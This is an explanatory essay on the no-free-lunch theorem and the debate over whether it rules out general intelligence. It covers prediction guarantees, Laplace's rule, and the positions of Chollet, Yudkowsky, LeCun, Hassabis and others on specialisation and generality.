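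Wolpert has long held a similar view. McDermott recounts that Wolpert imagined two professors competing to produce the better learning algorithm. Wolpert argued that betting on the one with the better record requires an assumption about how probable different universes are, and that nothing can justify this assumption in advance. McDermott replies with the anthropic principle, arguing that observers can evolve only in a universe regular enough for their predictions to come true, so our existence shows that we live in one. This explains why our past is regular. But a universe that stayed regular only until this morning would contain the same observers, so the argument seems to give no more assurance about tomorrow than past success does.

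### A guarantee against rivals

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland ask which predictors people could obtain, given what they already know, rather than trying to show that the world is simple. A reader who owns a copy of *Hamlet* needs only the title to find the whole text. Similarly, they measure a program's length on a computer that can look up all the information its user already has, including every known programming language. Like the universal prior, their ideal predictor weights programs by length, measured on this computer.

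They measure a predictor's loss on a sequence of bits by adding up log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to each bit that occurred. A predictor that always says 50% loses one bit every time. They prove that on any sequence,

loss of the ideal predictor − loss of a rival ≤ information the rival's code holds about the sequence + a constant

Information here means the number of bits that the rival's code would save in describing the sequence, for someone who already has everything the computer can look up. If the code holds 50 bits of such information, the ideal predictor loses at most 50 bits more than the rival, plus the constant, even over a billion predictions. A rival could win by a wide margin if its code contained next year's sports results, but not if it contained a billion random digits that have nothing to do with the sequence. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland also prove that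 no short program can be expected to create much information of this kind, so nobody can reliably write a much better predictor from what they already know.

The theorem does not guarantee good predictions. If the sequence comes from coin tosses, the ideal predictor does badly, and so does every other predictor not given the results in advance. The constant depends on the choice of computer. A suitable choice keeps it small, but it still matters for small problems. The whole 19-point function takes only about 81 bits to write down, so a constant of 100 bits would leave f(0) undecided. The theorem is also about prediction and does not help a search algorithm find a needle.

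No computer can run the ideal predictor, because this would require knowing which programs eventually produce more output and which run forever without producing any. For any predictor that a computer can run, a simple program can generate a sequence that defeats it by running the predictor and always outputting the bit to which it assigns the lower probability. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, also considers predictors with no limits on computation. He shows that any method of guessing the next bit is eventually always right on only countably many infinite sequences and fails on uncountably many, and that no method succeeds on every sequence where some other method does.

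The ideal predictor also has an adversarial sequence, in which each bit is the one to which it assigns the lower probability. It loses at least one bit at every step, while a rival with the sequence written into its code loses nothing. This does not contradict the theorem, because the rival's code holds about as many bits of information about the sequence as the ideal predictor loses.

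## Whether the theorem rules out general intelligence

Some researchers have concluded from the no-free-lunch theorem that general intelligence is impossible. François Chollet, who created the Keras software for neural networks, drew this conclusion in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He was arguing against the idea that an AI slightly better than humans at solving problems could design a better AI, which would design an even better one. Chollet wrote that there is no general intelligence and that "we know this for a fact" because no algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the passage and answers it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

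Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Averaged over all possible problems, all algorithms perform equally well.
2. A general intelligence would have to perform better than other algorithms, averaged over all possible problems.
3. Therefore, there can be no general intelligence.

The conclusion follows only if "averaged over all possible problems" means the same thing in both premises. In the theorem, the average gives every function equal weight, including functions with no pattern. Few people mean this average when they talk about general intelligence.

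### Equal on average, but over which problems?

Igel and Toussaint proved, as did Streeter, that all algorithms perform equally well on average only if each function is as probable as every rearrangement of its values. This condition fails if only functions with short programs are considered, or if simpler functions are more probable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem a trivial statement about random instances of a problem, and thought it was a bad sign that Chollet had cited the theorem when discussing the limits of AI.

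Yudkowsky explains the point with coin flips. Someone who considers all sequences of flips equally probable must still give heads a probability of 50% on the next flip after seeing a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule of succession allows learning from past flips. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is 5/6 after four heads and no tails. The rule assumes that the coin has some fixed bias, but not which side it favours.

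The table compares the total loss in bits, again the sum of log₂(1/p), of Laplace's rule and two predictors that never learn over 1,000 flips.

| Predictor | 500 heads, no pattern | 730 heads, no pattern | 70 heads, no pattern | Heads and tails alternate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% heads | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always 73% heads | 1,172 | 841 | 1,789 | 1,172 |
| Laplace's rule | 1,005 | 846 | 372 | 1,005 |

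Averaged over all possible sequences of 1,000 flips, no predictor has a lower loss than one that always assigns 50%. But Laplace's rule loses only five bits more than that predictor on a balanced sequence, and it saves 154 or 628 bits when the coin is biased. For the 73% coin, its loss is within five bits of that of a predictor given the bias in advance. A human would do better than Laplace's rule on the alternating sequence, because people notice alternation and the rule can't detect it. Yudkowsky ranks prediction under the universal prior above the human, since it can learn any pattern that a short program generates. He calls a predictor more general if it does well in a wider range of the environments that the real world is likely to produce. Generality in this sense is a matter of degree, and the theorem doesn't limit it.

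A 2025 article on AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI risk, also replies that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) has to work only in our universe, which has a great deal of structure. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* adds that a theorem that ruled out machine intelligence would rule out human intelligence too, because a human brain is also a physical system that processes information. This refutes the claim that machines can never match people, but it has less force against Chollet, who denies that people are generally intelligent.

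Defenders of the argument can find better support in Wolpert's own view. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he writes that he meant the uniform distribution only as a tool for comparing algorithms, not as a description of the world. He also proved a version of the theorem that averages over probability distributions. If every distribution over functions counts equally, then by symmetry each function has the same average probability, and all algorithms again perform equally well on average. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), he writes that, loosely speaking, there are "as many priors" that favour one learner over another as the reverse.

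So to show that a given learner will succeed, one must show that the world has structure the learner can exploit, not just that it has structure. Marcus Hutter was more dismissive in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009), calling the theorem's supposed lesson a myth because it fails if the world has any structure a computer could capture. Wolpert answers that such work assumes a prior that favours short programs, which is consistent with the theorem. He is right that this is an assumption. But the argument against general intelligence requires all learners to be equally good in the actual world, not just a lack of proof that some are better, and Wolpert does not claim that they are equally good.

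Few people would accept that claim in practice. Researchers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, holding back some of their data, testing each method on it and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert points out that, averaged over all possible functions, keeping the method that does worst works equally well. He finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer to do this. Anyone who takes the uniform average as a guide to the real world should be indifferent between the two choices and see no point in testing AI systems.

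### What a general intelligence would have to do

The second premise sets a standard that no human meets. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes two meanings of "general" in *Response to Blake Richards* (2022). A general proof covers every case, but someone who says that Boston has nice weather in general allows for some rain. Byrnes uses the second sense when he talks about AGI.

In *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, Byrnes replies to the neuroscientist Blake Richards, who had said in an interview that an AI "literally good at anything" is mathematically impossible. Richards then conceded that the theorem covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody would want an AI to do. For the tasks people care about, he said, there is no such proof, only his intuition that one system will never do them all. Byrnes describes an AI that does the work of every scientist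 in the world, a thousand times faster. Such an AI would be compatible with the theorem because it would be no better than anyone else at guessing the next roll of a fair die.

Some definitions of AGI do aim at universality. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), co-authored by Yann LeCun, mainly criticizes these. It argues that a definition of AGI should describe something feasible, and that definitions claiming true generality fail because no single algorithm works best on every problem. The theorem does imply this, because an algorithm that was never worse than another and sometimes better would have a higher average, which the theorem rules out. But an AI can be extremely capable without being the best at everything, just as a good doctor need not be the best in the world at treating each disease.

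Goldfeder and colleagues reject as infeasible the definition in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which measures intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, including every environment a computer could simulate. The theorem does not apply to this definition because Legg and Hutter weight environments by the universal prior rather than equally. Their definition also produces a score, so an agent can have some degree of universal intelligence without doing well everywhere. Goldfeder and colleagues also object that strong ability across so many environments would take unlimited resources. That may well be true, but it is an objection to demanding a very high score.

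### General relative to what?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues from the theorem that "general learning" has no meaning until somebody specifies a distribution of tasks, since a learner can beat chance only on some distributions. His definition of AGI therefore refers to a set of tasks, the probability of each, a measure of performance, and a budget for resources such as computing and memory. An AGI must succeed on most tasks drawn from the distribution, adapt to new ones within the budget, and meet several other conditions.

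He proves that the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution and not under another, by putting all the probability either on a task the agent does well or on one it does badly. He also proves that an agent's average score under the least favourable distribution equals its score on its worst task. Both results are correct, but they hold for any weighted average of unequal numbers, such as a student's exam marks, and have little to do with intelligence.

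Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can destroy an agent's generality, but his proof does not show this. It assumes a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and the agent fails on 1%, moving less than 4% of the probability onto tasks it fails cannot push its failure rate above 5%.

The universal prior does not provide an absolute standard either, because it depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any computable policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions that a computer can follow, some version of the universal prior makes that policy the only optimal one. Someone who picked the language maliciously could make a useless agent rank as the most intelligent.

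Majumdar is therefore right that generality is relative to a distribution of tasks, but this doesn't rule out AGI. The description "able to do the jobs that people are paid for" specifies the tasks only roughly, but well enough for people to argue about whether a system meets it. Chollet moved to a similar position. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he notes that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution, which the tasks that matter in our universe would not fit. He now treats general intelligence as a spectrum, measured by how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a chosen range of tasks. He still rejects universal intelligence as a goal, but accepts that people may build systems with broader intelligence than ours.

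### Are humans general?

LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025 that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS", because human intelligence is specialised and only seems general to us. Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as an example. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but it is not hard to write a program that plays far better. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

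Chollet offers more telling evidence. People are good at finding a short tour through a small number of points. When researchers asked for the longest tour instead, people did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. The two tasks are almost identical mathematically, but only the first resembles finding one's way around. People also solve puzzles much better in two dimensions than in three, and can hardly solve them in four.

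Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025), Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns, but argued that brains and today's AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program. In theory, such a system can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He thought it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

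Goldfeder and colleagues reply that time, memory and attention are always limited, and that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. They are right that Hassabis's standard ignores the limits that matter. The standard is also low. Even a lookup table can "learn" any function on a finite set of points if someone supplies every value, whereas a good learner needs little data.

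But their own count has the same flaw as the argument from the theorem, because it gives every function equal weight. A function that answers yes or no for each string of 100 bits has a full table of about 10³⁰ entries. Almost all such functions have no description much shorter than that table, so no brain or computer could store them, and nobody could write them down as tasks for somebody else. The count shows that humans are not universal, which Hassabis had not claimed. Chollet's tours and four-dimensional puzzles are better evidence of how general humans are on tasks that actually arise.

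The two sides disagree less than their terms suggest. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do and learn useful tasks that humans can't do. Most people would call such a system generally intelligent. If the theorem ruled out AGI in the ordinary sense, it would also rule out this system.

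### Inductive bias and the cost of breadth

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that every learner needs an inductive bias to do better than chance. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* shows this with a 19-point example.

A learner that needs a bias can still be general. A preference for simple functions, for example, is a bias that helps with images, tables of flight delays and number sequences. Chollet attributes people's ability to generalise to the assumptions they are born with. He lists expectations about solid objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and the layout of space. These help with a wide range of tasks because so much of the world contains objects, agents, numbers and space.

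Goldfeder and colleagues also claim that specialists beat generalists when energy or computing power is limited, and they present this as another way of stating the theorem. They argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so one that concentrates on a few will do better. But the theorem is about the number of evaluations, not the energy or computing power needed to choose them. It would hold even for a machine with unlimited energy, and a shortage of energy would still matter on functions for which the theorem fails.

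The energy argument also relies on the assumption that learning one task doesn't help with another. Suppose ten tasks each take 100 units of computing to learn, with 90 spent on skills that all ten require, such as reading, and 10 on skills specific to the task. Ten specialists would need 1,000 units, while one system could learn everything with 190. A specialist that used all 190 units on its single task might still be better at it. How much better depends on the tasks and can't be derived from a theorem about averages over all functions.

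There is evidence that breadth can reduce performance. Goldfeder and colleagues cite "negative transfer", in which training a network on one task makes it worse at another because the two compete for its capacity. They also point to AlphaFold, which transformed the prediction of protein structures and which DeepMind designed for that one problem. They doubt that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry could match a specialist at either task unless it contained specialised parts.

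Byrnes argues that a generally intelligent AI that had to fold proteins would download AlphaFold, or read the literature and invent it. Folding proteins and directing traffic have little in common, but working out how to build a system for each takes many of the same abilities. Richards had asked whether a collection of specialists that call on one another should count as an AGI, and Byrnes says it should. The forum post *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* adds that one system with a larger budget could combine many specialists, and that the advantage of specialising further eventually runs out, because accuracy at a task such as arithmetic cannot exceed 100%.

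Goldfeder and colleagues also note that planning is intractable in the worst case, so nobody should expect an agent that can plan in arbitrary environments to run efficiently. Arbital discusses a similar worry about protein folding, since finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is extremely hard in general. Proteins in living things still fold because evolution selected ones that fold reliably, and they need not reach their lowest-energy shape. Worst cases limit what a universal planner could do, but we can infer little from them about the plans people need.

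A stronger theorem could still exist. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, another forum post, dismisses the known no-free-lunch theorems as uninteresting because nobody needs an intelligence that works in all environments. But it raises the possibility that extending intelligence even to most environments is very hard, for reasons nobody has yet formalised. Until somebody proves this, how much a system loses by being general has to be measured. *orthogonality is expensive*, a forum discussion of the same trade-off, suggests that the size of this loss will determine whether a few general systems or many specialised ones dominate in the future.

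Today's AI models suggest that one system can do well at many kinds of task. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, considers them strong at both programming and mathematics. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he would probably have called them AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, although he thinks they still can't learn from experience. The theorem allows such breadth because mathematics and programming share structure that one system can exploit, whereas most of the functions the theorem averages over have no structure.
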